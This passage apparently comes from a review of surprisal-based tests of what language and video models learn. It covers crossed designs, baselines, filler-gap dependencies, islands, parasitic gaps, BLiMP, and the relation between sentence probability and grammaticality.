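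Their relative score adds up a model's plausibility ratings separately for the possible and impossible videos in a set, and counts an error if the possible total is lower. With surprise in place of plausibility, this amounts to checking whether the interaction is positive, which is the same logic as in the derivation.

Bordes and colleagues kept the sets of four in IntPhys 2. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle on it, and the ball either changes course or carries straight on. It can carry straight on only if the path is clear, and it can change course only if the obstacle is there.

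The same test design works for sentences. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) uses the link between a question word such as "what", called the filler, and the empty place where its noun would normally stand, called the gap. An English sentence must have both a filler and a gap, or neither.

| | No gap | Gap after "devoured" |
|---|---|---|
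| No filler | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise (grammatical) | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise (ungrammatical) |
| Filler | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise (ungrammatical) | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise (grammatical) |

The words "at sunrise" occur in all four sentences, so a tester can measure surprisal at the same words. The interaction is the surprisal in the two ungrammatical sentences minus the surprisal in the two grammatical ones. The interaction was typically about 4 bits in simple clauses for the recurrent networks in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019).

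A filler should make the absence of a gap more surprising and the presence of a gap less surprising. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports these two effects separately, because their total doesn't show which of them a model has learned. But each effect alone, unlike the total, can be distorted by a general difference in surprise after "what" and "that". Suppose the effects are 4 bits and 0 bits. The model may have learned only that a filler needs a gap. Or it may have learned both effects equally, at 2 bits each, while also finding everything after "what" 2 bits more surprising than after "that". It is safest to report the total along with both effects.

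### What crossing cannot remove

An interaction between context and outcome can reflect any link between them, not just the tested rule. For example, a test might fully cross two contexts, a cake in an oven and a cake in a freezer, with two outcomes, "hot" and "cold", so that each word appears equally often in plausible and implausible combinations. A model that has only learned that "oven" and "hot" tend to occur in the same texts will still show a positive interaction.

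*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by crossing two contexts with two sentences about a physical or social situation. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left or right, and the sentence to be judged puts the piano on Ali's right or left. The model has to assign each sentence a higher probability after the context that fits it. A sentence's overall frequency doesn't help, and a model that ignored the context would score 50%.

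As a check, the researchers also scored the items with a method that only adds up word vectors and measures how similar the sums are. It scored only 39%, perhaps because addition ignores word order, so "the ball is bigger than the crate" and its reverse get the same sum. Unlike the human participants, the language models tended to do better on the groups of items where this method did better. Word associations therefore seem to have helped the models with some items and hindered them with others, despite the crossing.

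Successive video frames usually look alike, so a model can detect that an object vanishing in plain view is unusual without having learned that objects persist. IntPhys therefore includes both visible changes and changes hidden behind a screen. Riochet and colleagues tested a network that predicted the outlines of objects five frames ahead. On object permanence, its relative error rate was 9% for visible changes and 49% for hidden ones. A second version predicted 35 frames ahead to span longer periods behind the screen, but its error rate on hidden changes was still 52%. The good result on visible changes was therefore not evidence that either network kept track of hidden objects.

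Even when a change is hidden, a model could detect it by comparing the number of objects at the start and the end. Some clips prevent this by having an object disappear and later return, so that the two numbers match. Human participants missed more of these double changes when they were hidden, and Riochet and colleagues suspect that people had been comparing the beginning with the end.

### Breaking the remaining links

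A test can weaken word association by using sentences that make no sense. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) tests grammar with real words in meaningless combinations, after the linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so the meanings of the words give little help in predicting the verb. Psychologists have more often used invented words with ordinary endings, which also removes anything a person could have remembered about a particular word. The endings can still show whether a noun is plural, so Studdiford and Misra gave their new words no spelling.

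*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) argues that nonsensical sentences are a problem for grammar tests. Its example is "the lie on the foot is flat", from a set of tests called Zorro. Oddness may change how strongly a reader or a model reacts to a grammatical error. A minimal pair can't cancel that effect, though BLiMP's designers argue that oddness doesn't matter because both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

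A stricter test sets the surface cue against the rule. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the nearest noun is singular but the verb must be plural. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to events by comparing an impossible sentence with a related word (a parking ticket given by a brake) to a possible sentence with an unrelated one (a ticket given by an explorer). A model that relied on association alone would get such pairs wrong.

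Passing a test of this kind is strong evidence that the cue in question doesn't explain the model's success, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule. If association makes the impossible sentence 3 bits less surprising and knowledge of the rule makes it 2 bits more surprising, the model will still prefer the impossible sentence by 1 bit. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) therefore doesn't require perfect performance in its tests with invented languages, whose correct answers look unusual by the standards of familiar languages. It counts a systematic shift towards the correct answer as success.

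Testers can also make changes that leave the rule intact and check that the expectation persists. Wilcox and colleagues lengthened the subject of their sentences by up to a dozen words, which doesn't change whether a filler needs a gap. Ivanova and colleagues made five versions of their items with different names, objects and places. Two models' accuracy varied by 7 percentage points across the versions, and people's by 2, so a small lead on one version would mean little.

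Bordes and colleagues rendered the video clips of five scenes three times each, with slight differences such as moving clouds. If these differences alter the surprise score as much as the violation does, the score is too noisy to use on that scene. Hristov and colleagues changed the colours in their clips without altering the simulated motion. A colour change has to last for the whole clip, because a sudden change in an object's colour may itself break a rule.

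### What each baseline rules out

A baseline is a simpler system that takes the same test. If the baseline passes, the test doesn't require the ability in question. If it fails, the surface regularities it could use were not enough to pass, but other surface regularities may be enough.

For language, the usual baseline counts word sequences. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, so it can't respond to anything further back. Its interaction was exactly zero on the filler-gap sentences of Wilcox and colleagues. It does much better when the relevant words are close together. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that the subject is right next to the verb in four of BLiMP's six tests of subject-verb agreement. A 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words was only slightly behind the neural models on those four. In the other two tests, a distracting noun comes between subject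 and verb, and the 5-gram model fell far below chance. Only those two tests can show that a neural model has learned more than short word sequences.

These results still don't show that the model has learned about subjects. In all six tests the subject is the first noun, so a model could pass by matching the verb to the first noun. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote simple rules of this kind, which ignore grammatical structure, for every test in both sets. The rules got 84% of the pairs right on BLiMP and 94% on Zorro. One Zorro test can be solved perfectly by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the". These scores show that a model could do well without grammar, but not that any model uses such rules, because the people who wrote them knew the answers. To exclude the first-noun rule, a tester needs sentences such as "Next to the cabinet, the keys are", where the first noun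 isn't the subject.

One baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture as the model under test but random weights. Garrido and colleagues used this baseline for V-JEPA. If the untrained network scores above 50%, the clips, the scoring or the architecture must favour the right answer, since the network has learned nothing about objects. If it stays at 50% and the trained model does well, the improvement came from training. But this doesn't show what the model learned, because a model also learns typical colours and motions from its training videos.

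To check the clips themselves for surface cues, Hristov and colleagues summarised each IntPhys 2 video by its average colours, the spread of its colours and the differences between its frames, then trained a linear classifier on these numbers to recognise impossible events. It was right 50.0% of the time on new scenes, so the crossing had removed these cues, at least in any form that a linear classifier could use. They also tested the surprise score by repeating a single frame for the length of a clip, so that nothing moved and nothing impossible happened. If the error on this still clip is as high as on the original, a high error on the original can't be taken as a sign of an impossible event.

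## What have surprisal tests found about grammar in language models?

Most early experiments on grammar tested LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read in a hidden state. Nothing in its design represents phrases or clauses, so researchers wanted to know whether it could learn rules that depend on them just by predicting words.

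### Agreement across intervening nouns

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested subject-verb agreement. They cut off about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences before a present-tense verb and checked whether a network expected the singular or the plural form. The hard cases contain attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". Most sentences have no attractor, and a network that received only the nouns before the verb still made errors in less than 5% of cases, so a high average score is weak evidence that a network has learned grammar.

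Linzen and colleagues trained one LSTM to choose the verb's number by giving it the correct answer for each training sentence. It chose the wrong number in 0.83% of test sentences overall and in 17.6% of those with four attractors, where the nouns-only network was wrong up to 84% of the time. They trained another LSTM only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. It favored the wrong form in 6.78% of sentences, and in the hardest ones it did worse than guessing. A far larger language model from Google was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. The researchers concluded that word prediction alone is not enough for a network to learn agreement.

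Two years later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* overturned that conclusion. A team that included Linzen trained new LSTMs on Wikipedia text to predict the next word. On the 2016 sentences, their model did almost as well as the network trained on the correct answers. The team credited careful tuning, though they did not establish which change mattered. Neither model size nor the amount of training text can explain the improvement, because the Google model was larger and trained on more text. The 2016 failure was evidence about particular trained networks, so it was a poor guide to what a network can learn from word prediction.

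### Nonsense sentences in four languages

The 2016 test left one surface regularity that a model could use. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can get the plural verb right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. The 2018 team removed this cue by replacing every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine such versions of each sentence and kept at least three words between the two words that had to agree. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

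| | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense | LSTM with a five-word window, nonsense | 5-gram model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

The LSTM lost between 7 and 14 points on nonsense sentences, so meaning had been helping, but it stayed well above the 5-gram model. In Hebrew and Russian, a network limited to a five-word window did almost as well as the full LSTM, so most of the nonsense sentences in those languages didn't require a long memory. This may be partly because other words carry the same information. In some Italian sentences, for instance, a nearby adjective agrees with the same noun and so indicates the correct answer. The gap between the two networks was widest in English, which makes English the best evidence for tracking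 a distant subject, but the English test was built from only 41 original sentences.

Native speakers of Italian took the same test and chose correctly in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, about 3 points more than the LSTM in each case. Sentences that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the LSTM. After the Italian for "orchard of rules truly", both people and the LSTM preferred the plural form of "pedestrian", which matches "rules", although the intended structure required the singular.

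People and language models can make similar agreement errors for different reasons. Lan, Chemla and Katzir point out in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024) that people make these errors when distracted or hurried, and make fewer when they have more time. They argue that when a network gives the wrong verb a higher probability, the fault lies in what it has learned. The errors are also distributed differently. People are much more likely to make them when the attractor is plural than when it is singular, while Linzen and colleagues found only a slight difference of this kind in their LSTM.

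### Unfinished clauses and garden paths

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) went beyond agreement between two words and tested whether models also track what a sentence still needs. After "As the doctor studied the textbook", a main clause has to follow, such as "the nurse walked into the office". Without "as", the sentence can end at "textbook". A model that tracks this should therefore assign lower surprisal to the main clause, and higher surprisal to an end after "textbook", when the sentence begins with "as".

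The study compared four models. Two were large LSTMs: the Google model, trained on about 800 million words, and the one from the 2018 agreement study, trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. The third explicitly builds a grammatical tree as it reads, and was trained on about a million words that people had annotated with such trees. The fourth was a small LSTM trained on the same million words without the trees. All four assigned lower surprisal to a main clause after "as", but only the Wikipedia LSTM and the tree-building model also assigned higher surprisal to ending the sentence without one. The Google model did not, although it had about nine times as much training text as the Wikipedia LSTM. A model can evidently learn to expect a main clause without learning that one is required, and all four models would have passed a test that measured only the expectation.

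The same researchers then used garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong analysis that a later word overturns. An example is "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". A reader first takes the vet to be what the dog scratched, and has to start again at "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents the misreading. The garden-path effect is therefore

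effect = surprisal of "took off" without the comma − surprisal of "took off" with the comma

All four models showed the effect. But a missing comma could raise surprisal for other reasons, so the researchers also replaced "scratched" with "struggled". "Struggled" can't take an object, so a reader who uses this fact shouldn't mistake "the vet" for one, with or without the comma. The effect was smaller with "struggled" in the two large LSTMs. If missing commas raised surprisal regardless of the verb, the effect would have been the same for both verbs, so these two models must have retained and used information about the verb across the six words in between. The other two models showed no reliable difference between the verbs.

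Other test sentences followed the pattern of "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". "Brought" looks like the main verb until "tripped" appears, and adding "who was" before "brought" prevents the misreading. Omitting those two words raised surprisal at "tripped" by 3.6 bits in the Wikipedia LSTM, 2.8 in the tree-building model, 1.9 in the Google model and 0.3 in the small LSTM. Omitting them should have no effect when "given" replaces "brought", because "given" can't be a main verb on its own. In the three better models, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Futrell and colleagues conclude that the networks treat the form of the verb as a noisy cue rather than as a strict rule.

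### The size of the surprise and the time readers take

In garden-path sentences, readers slow down at the word that overturns their first analysis. An influential theory in psycholinguistics holds that the time spent on a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. If surprisal fully explained the slowdown, a language model would predict its size as well as its location. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen tested this in 2021, and Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues tested it again in 2024. They estimated from ordinary sentences how many milliseconds each additional bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then applied that rate to garden-path sentences. Surprisal rises at the words where readers slow down, but it greatly underestimates the delay. As an invented example, if each bit adds 4 milliseconds, an increase of 3.6 bits predicts a delay of about 14 milliseconds, while the actual delay might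 be 100.

A little arithmetic suggests why the effect in bits stays small. Suppose a model has given the correct analysis a probability q all along, and "tripped" is possible only under that analysis. Compared with a sentence in which the analysis is certain, the extra surprisal is

extra surprisal = −log₂ q

An effect of 3.6 bits corresponds to a q of about 8%. The model would never have ruled out the correct analysis, so it would have little to revise when "tripped" arrives. A person may have settled on the wrong analysis and have to reinterpret the sentence, which takes time that the word's predictability doesn't reflect.

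People also slow down more when a wrong analysis fails if they have held it for longer. Futrell and colleagues found the reverse in the Wikipedia LSTM and their small model, where a longer ambiguous stretch made the effect smaller, and they found no reliable change in their other models. So the models' expectations depend on clause structure, but this is no reason to think that they process a misleading sentence as people do. The shortfall in milliseconds is not evidence that the models lack the structure, since a model could have learned the grammar perfectly and still keep two analyses open.

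### Islands

A filler such as "what" can be far from its gap, but some parts of a sentence can't contain the gap at all. The linguist John Robert Ross called these parts islands in 1967. The following sentences show one kind, a clause that begins with a word like "after".

- I know what the librarian placed on the wrong shelf. (grammatical)
- I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the shelf. (ungrammatical)

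To test for an island, a researcher measures the filler-gap interaction in each position and compares the results:

island effect = interaction outside the island − interaction inside it

If the interaction is 4 bits outside an island and zero inside it, the model does not connect fillers with gaps inside the island. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* explains that, in practice, researchers accept a significant decrease instead of requiring zero. This standard is lenient, but people's judgments about some islands aren't categorical either.

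Wilcox and colleagues (2018) ran this test on the two large LSTMs. They first established that both models connect a filler with a gap in subject, object and indirect object position, and that an earlier gap makes a later one less expected, as it should if each filler normally has one gap. They then found that the interaction shrank in clauses beginning with "after", "while" or "before", and in most relative clauses, such as "the painting that depicted". It also shrank in clauses beginning with "whether", though this result was less clear for the Wikipedia model.

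Neither model learned the subject island, a restriction on gaps inside subjects. English allows a gap in "I know who the family bought the painting by last year" but not in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction", where the phrase with the gap is part of the subject. The Google model connected fillers with gaps equally well in both positions, so it missed the restriction. The Wikipedia model connected them less well in both, so it wrongly extended the restriction to objects. Averaging over the two positions would have hidden these opposite errors.

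In 2018, Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli raised the possibility that islands might disrupt whatever a network was keeping track of because they are complicated. Their network gave ordinary yes-or-no questions such as "Did you see the lion that caught the gazelle?" a lower probability than the matching statements, but a higher one than questions that violated an island. Since a yes-or-no question has no filler and can't violate an island, they suspected that the network was reacting to complexity and word position.

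Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, tested whether islands weaken every long-distance expectation or only the expectation that a filler creates for a gap. As a control, they used the expectation that "actress" creates for "her". In "The actress got mad after they insulted her performance", the pronoun is inside the same kind of clause that blocks a gap. If complexity disrupts everything, the preference for "her" over "his" should weaken there too. It didn't weaken in any of the four neural models (the two LSTMs, GPT-2 and GPT-3), but the effect of a filler did. The same was true of relative clauses. So the models had learned something specific to fillers and gaps, and a general loss of information can't explain the result.

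They also examined a simple rule, "after a filler, expect a gap somewhere later", which needs no grammatical structure. The rule fails in a sentence like "The fact that she knows who shocked the jury surprised during the trial". The filler "who" comes before the missing object of "surprised", but it belongs to a clause inside the subject and can't supply that object. In sentences of this general type, the filler's effect fell in all four models, though GPT-3's results were not consistent with the correct rule when there was a gap. Distance alone did not explain the drop in the other three. These models still connected filler and gap across several layers of embedding, as in "I know who the footman believed the countess offended at the ball", and the filler's effect fell more at the boundary of the subject than from extra layers.

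The frequency of gaps in text also did not fully explain the models' expectations. A sample of newspaper English contained about 21,000 gaps in subject position and 12,000 in object position, yet GPT-2 and both LSTMs expected object gaps most strongly. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample is only a stand-in for the models' training text.

### BLiMP and its templates

Hand-written experiments like these usually have a few dozen sentences for each construction. BLiMP is much larger because it generates sentence pairs from templates. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which Katz describes as covering word forms, sentence structure and meaning. Researchers commonly report a single average across all the sets.

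That average is hard to interpret, because the hand-made rules of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues scored within three points of a masked model. Part of the problem is that templates put the same kinds of words in the same places in all 1,000 pairs of a set. A trick that works on one pair is therefore likely to work on most of the others, which makes the set closer to a single test than to 1,000 independent ones.

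A defender of BLiMP can argue that a language model trained on ordinary text would need to learn dozens of separate tricks by accident to pass the test without learning grammar. This argument is weaker for tricks that rely on regularities of ordinary English, such as matching the verb to the nearest or the first noun, because the training text of any model trained on English will contain them.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy also object that accuracy scores give full credit to a model that assigns the grammatical word a probability of 0.5001 and the ungrammatical one 0.4999, so they measure differences in bits instead. This excludes trivial preferences, but a surface cue can also produce a large difference. A control like the one with "actress" and "her" protects better against such cues, but researchers have to design one for each rule, which is a lot of work for a benchmark as broad as BLiMP.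 In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) defend comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, provided that both sentences express nearly the same message.

### Gaps that depend on other gaps

According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children know more about grammar than they could have learned from what they hear, so some of that knowledge must be innate. Islands are a standard example, because nobody tells children which questions are impossible. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy regard their island results as evidence against the argument in this case, since networks with no built-in grammar learned many of the islands from text.

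Lan and colleagues replied that the models had learned only the easy part. A gap in an island can become acceptable if the sentence has another gap elsewhere, in which case linguists call it a parasitic gap.

- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon. (ungrammatical)
- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon. (grammatical)

In the grammatical sentence, "who" refers to the person John is talking to, who is also the person who will be annoyed. A related pattern, across-the-board movement, requires a gap in both halves of a phrase joined by "and". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

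Researchers generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and tested seven models on them. In a direct comparison, a model passed if it assigned lower surprisal to "soon" than to "you" after "annoy". GPT-3 did best, with 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. No other model scored above 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second.

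The direct comparison is biased against the models, because "annoy you" is a common phrase and "annoy soon" is odd whatever comes before it. So Lan and colleagues also used a crossed comparison, in which a model passed if its preference for "soon" was greater after "who" than after "that". GPT-3 and another very large model, GPT-J, now did well, but GPT-2 stayed below 80%. A transformer (the type of network behind the GPT models) trained only on Wikipedia passed 56.7% of the time on across-the-board movement and only 14.4% on parasitic gaps.

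A score so far below 50% means that the filler usually made the later gap less expected. The network may have learned the general rule too rigidly. Wilcox and colleagues had found in 2018 that LSTMs expect one gap for each filler. In a sentence with a parasitic gap, the gap after "talking to" comes first, so a network following that rule would match the filler to it and be less likely to expect another. The experiment doesn't test whether the network failed because it overextended a rule in this way or because it hadn't learned one.

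By the estimate Lan and colleagues use, the Wikipedia text corresponds to about eight years of what a child hears, and GPT-3's training text to about 10,300 years. GPT-3's success is therefore weak evidence of what a child could learn. The Wikipedia model's failure could be due to a weak network as easily as to too little evidence in its training text. To find out which, the researchers added 200 artificial examples to the Wikipedia text and retrained the transformer.

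| | Direct comparison, before and after | Crossed comparison, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | 1.3%, then 5.3% | 14.4%, then 65.5% |
| Across-the-board movement | 13.7%, then 35.8% | 56.7%, then 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively infer that the network was capable of learning the patterns and that the original text had too few examples. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences, which makes pure memorisation less likely. But the added sentences had the form "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today", and the researchers acknowledge that a model could pass the crossed comparison just by associating "who" with words like "soon" and "that" with words like "you", wherever they occur. The extra examples would have strengthened that association. The researchers also trained the enriched model only once, so some of the change could be chance.

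### Newer models and smaller diets

In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), seven of eight models still failed the direct comparison, preferring the ungrammatical sentence in the vast majority of pairs. The exception was Meta's LLaMA. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) used ratings instead of surprisal, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, was close to perfect on parasitic gaps in English and did well in Norwegian. The findings are compatible because they concern different models, and because how common "annoy you" is does not affect ratings in the same way as surprisal. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, and the remaining dispute is over how much text a network needs to learn such patterns.

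The evidence is less favourable for models trained on small amounts of text. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026), experiments from 2025 found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words, roughly one to nine years of a child's input, did not learn the islands formed by "whether" or "after" clauses. Those experiments used stricter tests than the earlier ones, so the older LSTMs, trained on 90 million words, might not have passed them either.

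### Does learning carry over between constructions?

Like questions, clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion devoured") and topicalised sentences ("The gazelle, the lion devoured") have fillers and gaps. Many linguists derive all of these constructions from one abstract mechanism. If a network had learned that mechanism, extra training on one construction should improve its performance on the others.

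Katherine Howitt and colleagues tried this in 2024, using the retraining method of Lan and colleagues. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that training LSTMs on additional clefts or topicalised sentences made them no better at gaps or islands in the other constructions. An earlier study had found that LSTMs' performance on each construction closely followed its frequency in text. Both results fit a network that learns each construction more or less separately. They also limit what can be concluded from the earlier successes, because extra training on one construction did not improve another, even though the expectation about gaps carried over to new words, longer subjects and deeper embedding.

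The absence of transfer is still indirect evidence. A network might already have learned what the constructions share and lacked only details specific to the others, which more clefts would not supply. *Filling in the Mechanisms* also cautions that surprisal may not directly reflect a model's internal representations. Researchers have since intervened on the internal activity of newer models to look for the mechanism, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) reports that the constructions share part of it.

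## Can the probability of a sentence reveal knowledge of grammar?

The grammar experiments described so far use which sentence a model assigns higher probability as evidence about grammar, but probability is not the same as grammaticality. Noam Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", is not, although nobody was likely to say either. An ungrammatical sentence can even be more probable than a grammatical one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, contrast the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a long grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole.

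People often make the mistake in the first sentence and rarely have a reason to say the second, so the first, though ungrammatical, is almost certainly more likely. A model that matched ordinary text perfectly would give it the higher probability.

### The objection

People can tell when a sentence is unlikely but grammatical, or likely but ungrammatical. *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) argues that language models can't, because they can judge a sentence only by its likelihood. Katzir asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", which is common but doesn't agree with "duck". Katzir allows that later models may get such examples right, but maintains that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign"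 to models of this kind.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) tested the objection in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. If probability indicates grammaticality, they argue, a surprisal threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In tests of 13 models on two sets of sentences, one of them BLiMP, the best possible threshold classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly. They add that a model that needs a pair of sentences to tell grammatical from ungrammatical already differs from people.

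*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) argues that minimal pairs hide the problem, because ungrammaticality is the only source of surprise they contain. The team compares surprisal to a diner's look of disgust. Too much salt will cause that look, but so will too much oregano, so the look alone doesn't show that the food is too salty. To test this, they changed each of 50 ordinary sentences in four ways and measured the surprisal in eight models.

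| Version | Ending of "John was craving a glass of" |
|---|---|
| Original | cold water |
| Less frequent | cold beer |
| Ungrammatical | water cold |
| Pragmatically odd | cold tears |
| Semantically odd | cold laptops |

Surprisal was not a reliable sign of ungrammaticality. Endings like "cold laptops" consistently raised it more than ungrammatical endings like "water cold" did, and endings like "cold tears" raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones.

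These results show that the size of a surprise doesn't identify its cause. In a minimal pair, however, the tester already knows the cause, because the two sentences differ only in the error the tester chose. If a model assigns a lower probability to the ungrammatical sentence, it is evidently sensitive to that error. The test still doesn't show whether the model distinguishes ungrammaticality from other kinds of improbability.

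### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues worked out in 2025 why comparing pairs can succeed where a threshold fails. They start from how people produce text. A speaker has a message m and either puts it into words correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). Different messages can lead to the same string of words s, so its probability is a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

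The sum covers every message m and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message, P(g | m) is the probability that they express it correctly or incorrectly, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s.

They assume that each message has exactly one correct string and that errors are rare. Let ε be the small probability of an error at each step, and K the number of different errors someone could make there. If s is d errors away from the correct string, then

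P(s | m, g = 0) ≈ (1 − ε)/K × (ε/K)^(d − 1)

Each further error therefore makes a string much less likely. Now take a grammatical string s and an ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away from it. If no other message is a likely source of s′, the sums reduce to

P(s) ≈ P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m)

Both probabilities contain P(m), which cancels when we compare them, so the grammatical string is more probable by a factor of K/ε. If we suppose an error rate ε of 1% and K = 10 possible errors, that factor is 1,000, or about 10 bits.

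The cancellation requires both strings to have the same message. Hu and colleagues therefore define a minimal pair by meaning as well as form. The first string must correctly express a message. The second must be ungrammatical, exactly one error away from the first, and almost certainly an attempt at the same message, which they write as P(m | s′, g = 0) > 1 − δ for some small δ. "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" are not a minimal pair under this definition. A model might prefer the second only because people say "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

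### One moon or several

The researchers illustrate the framework with eight strings, made by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. On Earth, people are more likely to mention the moon than several moons. GPT-2 assigned a higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

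This can happen even when the model has learned the grammar. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the message about one moon is 10,000 times as probable as the message about several, and that each error divides the probability by 1,000.

| String | Relative probability |
|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 10,000 |
| The moon emerge (ungrammatical) | 10 |
| The moons emerge | 1 |

A speaker who knew the grammar perfectly but sometimes made mistakes would produce the strings in these proportions, and a perfect model of that speaker would also assign a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge".

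Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, including "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", because the two differ by a single letter. That is looser than their own definition, since the pair compares two messages. "The moon emerge" is much more likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges" than an attempt to talk about several moons. Changing the verb instead of the noun doesn't help, because "The moons emerges" could also be a slip for "The moon emerges". A tester can avoid the problem by choosing nouns whose singular and plural are about equally common.

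### Why a threshold fails

In the invented example, an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, but one message can be many millions of times less probable than another. A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can therefore easily be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence with a common one. Grammatical sentences also have no maximum length, so their probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. If a model gives even one ungrammatical string a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences will be less probable than that string.

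A model that had learned every rule of English, and also how often people make mistakes, would fail the threshold test too, so failing it is no evidence that a model hasn't learned grammar.

Hu and colleagues measured the separation in five sets of English sentences, using GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75, although the same models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of matched pairs. Correcting for length and word frequency helped a little. One of the two best scores was the syntactic log-odds ratio:

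SLOR = average over words of [log P(word | preceding words) − log P(word)]

Subtracting the second term removes the effect of how common each word is.

The poor separation fits the framework but is weak evidence for it, since a model that knew no grammar would also separate the sentences poorly. The case against the threshold test rests on the argument about a perfect model.

### Two predictions about pairs

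The framework makes two other predictions, and the researchers tested all three on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. One is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be positively correlated across pairs, because both depend on P(m). The correlation was strong in both languages. It generally weakened as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning, which the researchers estimated from the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate network computes to represent meaning). But a model that only counted single words would also show a strong correlation, because paired sentences share most of their words. The result does show that probability depends on much more than grammaticality, which neither side disputed.

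The other prediction is that the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair will correlate with the difference in log probability. This follows if ratings depend on how plausible the message is and how badly the sentence expresses it, because plausibility then cancels out within a pair. The researchers used existing ratings of sentences from a linguistics journal and a textbook of Chinese syntax. They first dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most, because the sentences in some pairs had little in common. One pair matched a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

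The differences correlated in both languages. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs that were less alike in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs before filtering and a narrower range of distances, so it is a weak test of the prediction. An earlier paper, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024), reported correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 in two OpenAI models between a sentence's surprisal relative to its partner and the share of people who accepted it. The correlations are negative because people accepted the more surprising sentences less often. This is better evidence than the first correlation, because the words that the two sentences share contribute much less to the difference.

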